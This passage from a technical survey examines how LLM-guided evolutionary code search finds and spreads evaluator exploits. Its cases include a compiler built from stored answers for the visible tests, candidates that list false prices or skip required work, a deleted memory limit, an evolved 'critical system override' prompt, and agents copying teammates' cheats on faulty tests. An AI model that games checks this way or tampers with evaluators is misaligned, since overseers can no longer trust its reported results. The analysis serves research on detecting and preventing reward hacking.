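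Repeating the runs could also change which system looked best. On Cloudcast, EvoX came last of the three after one run and first after forty. On Heilbronn, an average EvoX run reached 0.0296, while the best of forty reached 0.0352. Luck matters a lot even on a task that suits evolution. Anyone who compares systems on one run each can easily pick the wrong winner. Oved and colleagues could work out the best number and length of runs only afterwards, and they don't know how to predict them for a new task.

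Gupta and colleagues partly solved this problem by stopping weak runs early. A run's best score at the halfway point was a good guide to its final score. In the most successful version, they started 12 runs with a variety of strategies and cut these to five, then two, then one during the search. The average final score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% when they used the same budget for five complete runs of the baseline. The gain is small, but the method doesn't require knowing in advance which strategy suits the problem.

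### Which tasks reward selection

Oved and colleagues attribute the Heilbronn result to a long series of possible improvements, so that editing a good program keeps raising the score. They inferred this from the scores and did not measure how long the series is. On the other four tasks, with GPT-5 mini, a fresh sample was almost as good and much cheaper. Their explanation fits AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication program, which took 15 rounds of edits and did much worse without evolution.

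Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, provide some separate support. They gave each method $20 per problem, which accounts for the different prices of reading and writing tokens. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems. ShinkaEvolve did better on Heilbronn, reaching 0.0356 against 0.0334 for sampling. With only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, both the overall count and the Heilbronn gap could be partly luck.

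Gideoni and colleagues also showed the model earlier programs chosen at random from those that ran successfully. This method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems. On Heilbronn it reached 0.0365, the same as AlphaEvolve. Some of evolution's advantage may therefore come from having earlier programs to build on, even when the outer loop does not favour the highest-scoring ones.

How people set up a problem can matter more than whether the search uses selection or independent sampling. On one problem in analysis, where lower is better, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached the same bound of 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, all three reached 0.3482 with solutions that the original version excluded.

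A strong enough model may not need an outer loop. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of results on mathematical problems, most of which came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

Selection therefore seems most useful for problems that require a long series of small improvements, when the evaluator can detect each one and the model can't make them all in a single attempt. A user can test for this with fairly little compute by drawing independent samples until the best score levels off, then checking whether edits to the best program still raise the score.

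## How planning and selection together find flaws in an evaluator

An archive can collect the parts of an exploit one at a time, just as it collects real improvements. Suppose an evaluator times sorting programs on three lists that never change. A program could store the sorted version of each list and return it without sorting. Turning a real sorting program into this exploit takes three changes, one for each list. Assume each call to the proposer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the next change.

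| How the search finds the exploit | When this applies | Calls needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All three changes in one call, by chance | Only the slowest list counts, so one or two stored answers don't raise the score | 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 billion |
| One change at a time, by selection | The score is the average speed, so each stored answer raises it and the archive keeps the program | 1,000 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 3,000 |
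| The whole exploit at once, by planning | The proposer realizes that the lists never change, and writes the full exploit in 1 call out of 20 | 20 |

Oved and colleagues gave each system 8,000 candidates per task, split into 40 runs of 200. In a single run of 8,000 calls, the probability of finding the exploit would be about 8 in a million by chance, almost 99% with selection, and practically 100% with planning. Across the 40 separate runs, the probability with selection would fall to less than 5%, because each run starts with a new archive. The probability with planning would stay the same, because planning doesn't depend on earlier calls.

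The probabilities are invented, and the totals depend on simplifying assumptions. The figure of 3,000 assumes the changes must come in a fixed order. If any order works, the average is about 1,800. The 3,000 figure also assumes the outer loop always edits the program with the most stored answers. If only one call in ten edits that program, the second and third changes take 10,000 calls each, for a total of 21,000. The figure of one billion assumes the loop discards changes that don't raise the score. Some loops, including hill sampling and those with a MAP-Elites grid, can keep them.

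Chance can't realistically produce an exploit that needs two or three rare changes, because each one multiplies the wait by 1,000. Selection fails if a partial exploit scores worse than its parent, for example because checking for the stored list slows the program down on the other two. Planning fails if the proposer has too little information about the evaluator or predicts a flaw that isn't there. It also fails if the model won't write exploits, and Biddulph and Carroll's proposers seemed reluctant to suggest them.

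### A planned jump, then selection

A search can also plan one part of an exploit and find the rest by selection. Suppose another evaluator tests sorting programs on very long lists. It checks that the output has the right length but compares only the first 100 items with the correct answer. A program can exploit this by sorting just the 100 smallest items and adding the others in any order.

This exploit also takes three changes: code that finds and sorts the smallest items, code that adds the remaining items, and a cutoff of 100. The first two are useless separately. For example, a program that sorts the smallest items but omits the rest fails because its output is too short. But a proposer can write both pieces in one edit if it infers that the evaluator may check only the start of each list. Suppose this happens in 1 call out of 50, with a cautious cutoff of 10,000 items. The new program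 is somewhat faster, so it stays in the archive.

The proposer has no information about how many items the evaluator checks, so suppose each later call has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the cutoff to 100. On average, the search needs 50 + 1,000 = 1,050 calls.

Selection alone would take about 1,001,000 calls, because without planning the first two changes would have to appear together by chance. Planning alone would take 50 × 1,000 = 50,000 calls, because without an archive the proposer would have to make the jump and guess the cutoff in the same call. The combination is almost 50 times as fast as planning alone and more than 900 times as fast as selection alone. In practice, finding the cutoff would be even easier, because every cutoff between 100 and 10,000 also raises the score, so the search could approach 100 in steps.

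Combining planning and selection has no such advantage when either is enough to find the exploit alone. Selection doesn't need a planned jump if every change toward the exploit raises the score, and the proposer doesn't need an archive if it can write the complete exploit itself. If the proposer has no reason to try the jump, the search can make it only by chance.

Selection doesn't always help to find flaws in practice either. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), a model looked for known loopholes in 32 simulated regulations. Evolutionary search found 53.4% of the loopholes, and best-of-n sampling found 53.8% with the same number of attempts.

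### The limit on best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling can move only a limited distance from what the model would write anyway. Researchers usually measure this distance with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the model writes output *y* in a single call, and *q*(*y*) the probability that the whole procedure returns *y*. The divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

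The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as the procedure favours outputs that the model rarely writes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. For example, if the model writes a certain output one time in 20 and the procedure always returns it, the divergence is log 20, or about 3 nats.

For best-of-n sampling, the limit is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

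The formula comes from ranking all possible outputs by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of *n* draws then has probability density *n* *u*<sup>*n*−1</sup> at rank *u*. The average logarithm of that density is the right-hand side of the formula.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers had treated it as exact. For instance, if a model has only two possible outputs, equally likely, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.7 nats, however many samples one draws.

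For *n* = 8,000, log *n* is about 8.99 and the fraction is almost 1, so the limit is about 8 nats. It rises slowly, to about 10 nats at 60,000 samples.

Best-of-n sampling also makes an output at most *n* times as likely as in a single call. With 8,000 samples, an exploit that the model writes once in a billion calls has at most an 8 in a million chance of winning. But an exploit that the model writes once in 20 calls will almost certainly appear, and will win if it has the highest score. The divergence is then only about 3 nats, well within the limit.

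### Why the limit does not cover a loop

The proof assumes *n* independent draws from one fixed distribution. In evolutionary search, earlier scores affect which parent the proposer edits, so the distribution changes during the run. In the example with three stored lists, a call that starts from the honest program has a one in a billion chance of producing the full exploit. Yet with selection, almost 99% of runs of 8,000 calls produce it. The divergence between the output of one such call and the output of the run is more than 20 nats, compared with a limit of 8 for independent sampling.

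*BOND* (2024), a paper on training models to imitate best-of-N sampling, describes how repeated rounds compound. Taking the best of N samples from a model that already imitates best-of-N is equivalent to taking the best of N² from the original model, and M rounds are equivalent to taking the best of N^M. Three rounds of best-of-20 are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-8,000. Evolutionary search differs somewhat, because showing the proposer one good parent doesn't teach it to write every good program as often as best-of-N sampling would. But each round still starts from what the last one found, so a limit on a single round does not apply to the whole run.

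Wahi points out that when a system optimizes a prompt and then uses best-of-n sampling, the limit on how far sampling moves the output is measured from what the model writes with the new prompt. It doesn't limit the distance from what the model wrote with the original prompt, and one can't simply add the divergences of the two steps to get that distance.

### How exploits multiply in the archive

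Once the archive contains an exploit, selection can spread it while the proposer creates more. The *Price equation*, which George Price developed for evolutionary biology, separates the two effects. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes it as

$$\Delta\bar z = \sum_i (\Delta q_i)\, z_i + \sum_i q_i'\,(\Delta z_i)$$

Parents are either exploits (*z* = 1) or honest programs (*z* = 0), so the average of *z* is the share of exploits. The first sum measures the effect of selection, where Δ*q* is the difference between a kind's share of the archive and the share of offspring that descend from it. The second sum measures what biologists call *transmission*, where Δ*z* is the average difference in *z* between parents of one kind and their offspring, and *q*′ is the share of offspring with parents of that kind.

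Suppose an archive holds 100 programs, 10 of which are exploits, and the outer loop draws each exploit as a parent three times as often as each honest program. If all offspring resemble their parents, 30 of every 120 offspring will be exploits. Selection will have raised the share of exploits from 10% in the archive to 25% among the offspring.

Now suppose the proposer also turns 10% of the honest parents' offspring into exploits. That adds 9 exploits, for a total of 39 out of 120, or 32.5%, so biased transmission has contributed another 7.5 percentage points. The bias can also lower the share of exploits. If the proposer also repaired 9 of the 30 offspring of exploits, the share would return to 25%.

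Selection can't produce the first exploit. If the archive has none, the first sum is zero, and any exploits among the offspring must come from the proposer. With random mutation, transmission would often work against selection, since a random change is more likely to break a working exploit than to create one. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes the balance between "selective improvement and transmission decay" in biology. A language model that can predict what the evaluator will score highly can instead introduce exploits, so that transmission and selection both make them more common.

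If the offspring replaced the whole archive each round and all the rates stayed the same, selection alone would raise the share of exploits from 10% to 25%, 50% and 75% over three rounds. With the biased proposer, the shares would be about 33%, 63% and 85%. The Price equation does not provide these assumptions. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) explains that the equation covers a single generation, and that later ones depend on the full distribution of the population. An exploit with an enormous score may also be drawn far more than three times as often as other programs. Ishibashi and colleagues warn that one such program can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search nearly meaningless.

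Frank considers the Price equation's separation of selection from transmission useful, though he agrees with critics that the equation is true of any population by definition. For evolutionary search, its main weakness is that the transmission term includes everything except selection, so it would count an exploit the proposer planned the same way as one caused by a coding mistake. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) used the equation to track the separate contributions of selection and variation during a search. To do the same for exploits, someone would have to check both parents and offspring, because an exploit and a real improvement can't be distinguished by score alone.

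### Why the location of the flaw matters

In a September 2026 paper, Wahi argues that a method's distance from the model's starting behaviour does not show how vulnerable the method is to exploits. The paper compares changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting its prompt, and examines how far the evaluator's average score can exceed the true average quality of the outputs under each method.

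If the largest possible error at each distance is known, limiting the distance puts an upper bound on the error. Distance alone doesn't determine the actual error, since a method may move far through outputs that the evaluator scores accurately, or reach one that it scores much too high after a short move.

Wahi illustrates this with three outputs that a model writes equally often. All are worthless, but the evaluator gives the second a score of 1 and the others 0. One method can change the probabilities from a third each to 70%, 15% and 15%, a divergence of 0.280 nats. Another can change them to 33%, 40% and 27%, a divergence of 0.013 nats. Only the smaller change makes the overrated output more common, so the method that stays much closer to the original probabilities has the worse potential exploit.

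Wahi also derives a ceiling that doesn't require knowing the error at each distance. If the evaluator's errors span a range of *M*, then moving *d* nats can change the average error by at most

$$M\sqrt{d/2}$$

The average can't change by more than *M* in any case, so this guarantee is informative only below 2 nats. The limit for best-of-n sampling passes 2 nats at about 20 samples, so the guarantee is uninformative at 8,000 samples.

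A larger example has five possible outputs and two evaluators. One overrates two rare outputs, and the other overrates the most common one.

| Output | How often the model writes it | True quality | Score when the flaw is in rare outputs | Score when the flaw is in the common output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
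| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A single draw has an average true quality of 0.31. When the flaw is in the rare outputs, best-of-n sampling improves on this at first because it mostly picks output c, and average quality peaks at 0.68 with eight samples. As *n* grows further, outputs d and e turn up more often and are picked instead. Average quality falls to 0.29 with 100 samples, lower than with no selection, and eventually approaches 0.10. When the flaw is in the common output, even a second sample makes the result worse.

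Wahi also includes a simple stand-in for prompt editing, which can shift the probabilities only along one fixed scale and only up to a limit. When the flaw is in rare outputs, the method's final average quality is 0.60, because it can't shift the probabilities far enough to concentrate on output e. When the flaw is in the common output, the final average quality falls to 0.04. A restricted method can therefore be fairly safe from a flaw in rare outputs but have almost no protection from one in a common output.

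Wahi can rank two methods only when one can produce every distribution that the other can, and more. The broader method's worst possible exploit is then at least as bad as the other's, but that method may need far longer to find it. In the sorting examples, chance, selection and planning can all produce the same programs and differ only in how many calls they need.

### How quality falls while the score rises

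Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how real quality changes as a method optimizes a flawed score. Their evaluators were *reward models*, which learn to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimized against them, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell, an effect Gao and colleagues call *overoptimization*.

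They found that two formulas fit the gold score well. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, these are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α describes the early gains and β describes how strongly overoptimization reduces them. Each method has its own values of α and β. For best-of-n sampling, the formula predicts that the gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results from up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

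Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to get similar results. Each of its steps changes the model produced by the previous one, whereas best-of-n sampling always draws from the original model. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods. They add that a very small but well-targeted change can greatly alter behaviour, which fits Wahi's argument about location.

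Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that, under fairly general conditions, true quality under best-of-n sampling changes direction at most once as *n* grows. This makes the best *n* easier to find if there is an independent measure of quality. The result again depends on drawing from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover evolutionary search, where quality could rise for hundreds of calls, collapse when one edit makes the program return an empty list, and recover if someone fixes the evaluator.

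For learned evaluators, more training data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

where *M* is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and *K* is the allowed KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimization brings no more real improvement. If data is the bottleneck, doubling the gain requires about the fourth power of the original number of comparisons, such as 100 million instead of 100.

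The size of the evaluator's rare errors also matters. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that if very large errors are common enough, some models can score arbitrarily high while being no more useful than the original model, even with a penalty on KL divergence from it. The reward models they tested did not seem to have such errors. Code that scores programs may be more prone to them, since a bug in it can give a useless program almost any score.

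### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Overoptimization is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and each has a counterpart in evolutionary search.

- *Regressional*: the score is true quality plus random error, so the winner is usually both good and lucky. A prompt that wins on a few dozen examples is a typical case.
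- *Extremal*: selection reaches unusual candidates for which the score no longer indicates quality. Speed is a sensible measure for ordinary sorting programs, but not for one that returns an empty list.
- *Causal*: someone changes a thing that goes along with quality but doesn't produce it. Good compliance explanations often contain standard legal terms, but adding those terms to a weak explanation, as one of Wahi's optimized prompts did, doesn't make it better.
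- *Adversarial*: an agent with different goals takes advantage of the measure. Whether a proposer can count as such an agent is a separate question.

Random error makes the winner worse than its score suggests, but not normally worse than the alternatives. If true quality and error both follow a normal distribution and vary equally, about half of a candidate's lead over the average is real, so higher-scoring candidates are still better on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in their gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart.

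Selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal kinds of Goodhart failure. The causal kind requires an intervention, and a proposer intervenes whenever it edits a program to raise the score. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution only in a footnote, as a process in which new states come from previously selected ones. Their simple models don't cover a loop that combines such interventions with selection.

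Gao and colleagues did not expect the adversarial kind, because their models, all from the GPT-3 series, were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately. They warned that their formulas might fail for models that can do so.

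## Exploits found in practice and how they spread

Some exploits are planned, and others are coding mistakes that selection kept. The best evidence of a plan is a stated reason, or a program that makes sense only as a way around the evaluator. A small, common coding error suggests an accident. Many accounts give only the program and its score, which isn't enough to tell whether the exploit was planned.

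### Loose tolerances

Computers store most decimal numbers only approximately, so code that checks geometry usually treats two distances as equal if they differ by less than some tiny amount. In a November 2025 blog post, Terence Tao described how AlphaEvolve exploited this tolerance during the project on 67 mathematical problems. The task was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, so the distances between them were close enough to pass the check.

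If the code ignores differences below a billionth, for example, it treats four corners that lie within a ten-billionth of each other as equally distant from every other corner. The real problem requires exactly equal distances, so the polygon did not solve it.

Tao's post doesn't explain why the language model would have chosen those positions, and it may not have chosen them. Georgiev and colleagues normally used search mode when they wanted a construction, so a numerical optimizer inside the evolved search program could have drifted toward clustered corners by itself.

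The team guarded against a similar exploit in the moving sofa problem, where the goal is to find the largest flat shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. If the evaluator checks the sofa's position only at certain moments, the sofa can pass through a wall between checks.

### Constraints that nobody wrote down

The largest false gain in the token-matched comparison by Oved and colleagues came from a missing check in the evaluator. Programs had to schedule 300 database transactions to finish as early as possible, but the evaluator did not check that all 300 were scheduled. One program scheduled only three, so it finished much sooner and scored about 21,000, five times as much as the best independent sample. The best complete schedules scored about 4,400.

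*Let the Barbarians In* describes a similar exploit in a load balancer. Some language models consist of many smaller networks, called experts, which run on different chips, and the balancer has to spread the work evenly among the chips. One candidate gave 97% of the experts zero weight and got a high balance score. The paper also describes a candidate for Cloudcast, the data-transfer task, that left out some of the data and appeared to cut costs by 90%.

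It is unclear how any of these exploits arose. Skipping most of the work is an obvious way to raise such a score, so a proposer could have planned it. But an ordinary bug might also make a scheduling program stop after three transactions.

There is better evidence for a case where the missing constraint was a memory limit. While a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a cache, which can take up as much memory as the model. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for rules that decide which tokens to keep when the cache has to shrink. The score measured how well the model still handled long texts, so a rule that kept every token would beat any rule that shrank the cache.

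In one batch of four runs, two reported a score of 95.6, the same as with no compression at all. A correct program ends with a line like this:

```
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]
```

The function `argpartition` rearranges the positions of all the tokens so that the *k* most important come last, and `[-k:]` then takes only those *k*. Both winning programs had lost the `[-k:]`, so they returned every token. Poudel and colleagues restored it and retested both policies, this time discarding 88% of the cache. The policies scored 68.2 and 27.0.

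The same characters disappeared in a later run of 1,500 edits, this time from code that the proposer was supposed to leave alone. Comments in the file marked the part it could edit, but OpenEvolve did not enforce the markers, and its default prompt did not mention them.

This looks like an accident that selection kept. Leaving out `[-k:]` is an easy mistake, and in the later run the proposer was a fairly small model with its reasoning turned off. Earlier in that run it had also damaged another locked part of the file, cutting a data structure from 22 fields to five, which suggests careless editing rather than an attack on the memory limit. The mistake had to happen only once for selection to keep it, and a long run made that likely.

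### Data that the candidate supplies

Cloudcast's evaluator had another flaw. Each candidate submits a plan for sending the data and a description of the network, and the evaluator calculated the cost from the prices in that description instead of from its own copy. Some candidates delivered all the data but listed prices far below the real ones, including EvoX's best result on the task.

This exploit is hard to notice because running the program again gives the same false price. Oved and colleagues could detect it only by comparing the submitted network with the original.

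The reason the prices changed was not reported, and it may be innocent. A program that plans routes may temporarily lower the price of a link it already uses, so that later routes are more likely to share it. If the program then submits its altered copy of the network, the evaluator calculates the cost from the altered prices. A proposer that had read the evaluator's code could also have changed the prices on purpose.

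### Tests that never change

The clearest example of a planned exploit comes from *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), in which coding agents built large programs from scratch. The agents could see one set of tests, and the researchers hid another. An outer loop chose which version of the program to work on next.

One task was to write a compiler for C. In one run, the agent compiled the visible test programs with GCC, an existing compiler, and saved the results in a table of 2,900 lines. Its own "compiler" recognized each test program and looked up the saved result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

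The agent could not have built the lookup table by mistake, because it had to collect the tests, obtain the answers from another compiler and write code to look them up, none of which helps to compile a new program. An earlier version in the same run was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The outer loop compared only visible scores, so it chose the table instead.

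### Models as evaluators

A candidate can also mislead a language model that evaluates it. Dharna and colleagues describe a case from ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles and sorts them into a MAP-Elites grid by the skills they require. One model wrote a puzzle for a requested set of skills. A second model, the labeler, read the code and judged which skills the puzzle actually required.

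In an experiment that started with only three puzzles, the first model began its programs with comments listing impressive skills, such as tree traversal, even when the code was a simple script that didn't need them. The labeler copied these lists, so most of the grid filled up and the collection looked far more varied than it was.

Dharna and colleagues' account doesn't establish their claim that the generator lied. The prompt had asked for those skills, so a model would naturally write a comment naming them above its attempt, even if the attempt failed. The labeler's mistake would then have let the failures into the archive without any planned deception.

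Selection seems to have mattered more in Rainbow Teaming, which evolved prompts to make a language model give unsafe replies. A classifier scored each reply by how likely it was to be unsafe. According to Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, repeated changes produced prompts so unlike ordinary text that the classifier began to mistake safe replies for unsafe ones. The archive filled with prompts that didn't work. Odd wording that confuses a classifier is hard to plan but easy to find by trying many variations, so it probably arose by chance and was kept by selection.

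A candidate's text sometimes reveals its purpose. In another experiment from the 67-problem project, AlphaEvolve evolved questions for weaker language models to answer in a logic puzzle about a prize behind a door. One question with a perfect score opened with the announcement of a "critical system override" and included an order to tell the truth. Selection may have refined the wording, but the question was plainly an attempt to override the model's instructions.

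### Candidates that change what is measured

If the proposer can rewrite the whole file, it may alter the limits that the evaluator relies on. In *Let the Barbarians In*, one task was to place language models on chips with limited memory. A candidate deleted the variable that held the memory limit. When the program later tried to read the limit, it caught the resulting error and continued as if there were no limit.

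The two changes fit together so well that they look planned, but the proposer could also have deleted the variable by mistake. Language models often write code that catches any error and carries on, and that code would have kept the mistake from stopping the program. The study doesn't report which happened.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system in which coding agents rewrite their own code, one agent removed the markers that the evaluator used to detect hallucinations. The deletion disabled the check, but doesn't by itself show whether the agent meant to do so.

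### How often exploits occur

Oved and colleagues checked the best program from each of their runs. With GPT-5 mini as the proposer, the best program was an exploit in 3 of 120 runs on transaction scheduling and in 22 of 120 on PRISM, where some programs served only 2% of the requests. On Cloudcast, the best programs from 2 of the 113 runs they could check sent no data, and those from another 2 reported false prices. They found no exploits in circle packing or the Heilbronn problem, where the evaluators check the output themselves. When they used Gemini 2.5 Flash on transaction scheduling, all 118 of the best programs they examined scheduled every transaction.

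Even a rare exploit can determine the result, because people usually run a search many times and keep the highest-scoring program. If 2.5% of runs end in an exploit, as on transaction scheduling, a set of 40 runs will contain at least one about 64% of the time. If that exploit scores five times as much as any legitimate program, it will be the program they keep.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) reports much higher rates. A public score guided each search, and a private test then measured something closer to the intended task. The public score improved without any improvement on the private test in 73.8% of optimizations on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench.

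The study used 43 tasks from KernelBench and ten from ALE-Bench. Each KernelBench task was to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The public score was the kernel's speed when it ran alone, and the private test was whether it made training a whole model faster. The ALE-Bench tasks included packing and scheduling problems, and their public score used a few test cases while the private score used the full hidden set. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the tasks in a tree search that, like evolutionary search, picks earlier programs to edit.

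Some of the failures were probably exploits in the usual sense. A kernel can gain speed by switching off calculations that training needs, or by handling only the data sizes that appear in the test. But the study also counts real improvements that don't matter. If a kernel takes up 1% of the training time, making it twice as fast saves at most 0.5%, which measurement noise could easily hide. The rates therefore measure how often a better score was misleading, not what the models intended.

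Longer searches made the KernelBench scores more misleading. The share of tasks whose public score improved exceeded the share whose private score improved by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. Some increase was to be expected, because a longer search has more chances to raise the public score, but most of the additional public gains brought no private gain. Zhao and colleagues, who reprint the study in *SpecBench*, suggest that the search finds most of the real improvements early and increasingly selects exploits later.

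*SpecBench* used 30 larger tasks and measured the gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests. More search did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the gap widened. The researchers read the programs and found few deliberate exploits. More often, the parts of a program worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test, each of which used a single feature, but only 35% of the hidden tests, which combined features.

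Part of that gap reflects unfinished work, because a gap can appear without any search against the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, without using their tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points, mainly because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject.

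Stronger models had smaller gaps in *SpecBench*, but in Ishibashi and colleagues' circle-packing runs the stronger model produced all the exploits that the checking agent flagged. These results may be compatible because a stronger model leaves less work unfinished, which narrows the gap, but may also be better at finding flaws in an evaluator.

Exploits can become less common even when a search selects on a score. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search that evolved the agents themselves and selected them by a numerical grade. The researchers then tested successive agents on kernel tasks not used for selection, using the same comparison between a kernel's speed in isolation and its usefulness in a larger program. The later agents exploited the score less often. The test covered only 38 cases, and it doesn't show which changes to the agents caused the drop.

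### Self-critique

The KernelBench study also tested whether a model could detect when the search was exploiting the benchmark. At certain points, the model received the search history, including the edits and their scores, and checked it for exploitation. If it flagged exploitation, later prompts included a warning. The table shows how often a public gain came without a private one, averaged over the three models.

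| When the model reviewed the search | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

On KernelBench, reviewing 15% of the steps or every new best score lowered the rate by 17 to 19 points, while reviewing 10% or 20% of the steps did not help. Chance may account for part of the difference, since there is no obvious reason for 15% to work better than 10% or 20%. Reviewing every new best score makes more sense because that is when a successful exploit would first appear. It gave the best result on KernelBench but the worst on ALE-Bench, where it raised the rate by more than 20 points. That increase is also uncertain because it comes from only ten tasks.

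The reviews were only advisory. The outer loop still ranked programs by the public score, so if the model ignored a warning and kept an exploit, selection continued to favour programs that used it.

### Spread through the choice of parents

An archived program that uses an exploit is likely to be chosen as a parent because of its high score, and most edits will preserve the exploit. For example, if the parent schedules three transactions, most edited versions will also schedule three.

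In the worst of Oved and colleagues' transaction-scheduling runs, the 69 highest-scoring programs differed in their code but all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates scored at its level. In three runs, the exploit filled the whole upper part of the archive. Once that happens, most of the run's effort goes into editing a program that is already useless. The researchers had to leave these three runs out of the corrected comparison.

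A varied archive gives only limited protection against exploits. In a MAP-Elites grid, an exploit replaces any lower-scoring legitimate program in its cell. When edits make some copies of the exploit longer or more complex, those copies move into other cells and replace the legitimate programs there. Islands slow the spread, but most systems sometimes copy programs between them. FunSearch's regular restarts of its weakest islands would also help an exploit reach new ones.

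An exploit can also make the search lose a real discovery. In the longer run by Poudel and colleagues, edit 1,073 produced a legitimate cache policy that scored 90.7. It used the same three measures of a token's importance as the best policy the researchers had found with more guidance, even though the run had started from a very different program. By edit 1,264, the version that kept the entire cache ranked first with 95.6, and the search did not retain the legitimate policy. The researchers found it only by going back through the run.

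### Spread through imitation

An exploit can also spread to programs that don't descend from the one where it first appeared. If another program in the prompt contains an exploit, the proposer can add it to a parent that lacks it. This counts as transmission in the Price equation.

The most detailed evidence on imitation comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), in which agents worked on programming problems alone or in teams. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' programs, much as a proposer reads programs from an archive. This was not evolutionary search, since no outer loop chose parent programs for the agents.

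Each problem had one faulty test that every correct program would fail. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test required.

Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, 7% of its agents cheated. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

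| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted, so imitation depends heavily on the model.

Some agents also cheated when the record was empty and they had no example to copy. When the instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone with an empty record cheated. Without that statement, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. A proposer in an evolutionary search usually knows that the score decides which programs survive, and this may have a similar effect.

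A teammate's cheat could encourage imitation by showing a method that works and, if it is labeled "accepted", by suggesting that the method is allowed. To separate these effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. The agents copied it far more often when it was labeled as accepted, and some cited the acceptance as their reason. In one experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

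Examples of cheating influenced agents even without approval. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, almost always marked as rejected, 59 still cheated. If proposers behave the same way, an exploit given a low score could still spread if it appears in the prompt.

Agents also adopted cheats written by other agents much more often than cheats written by the experimenters, 48 times out of 84 compared with 11. This matters in evolutionary search because nearly every program in the prompt comes from a language model. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a filter that looks for near-identical programs could miss this kind of spread.

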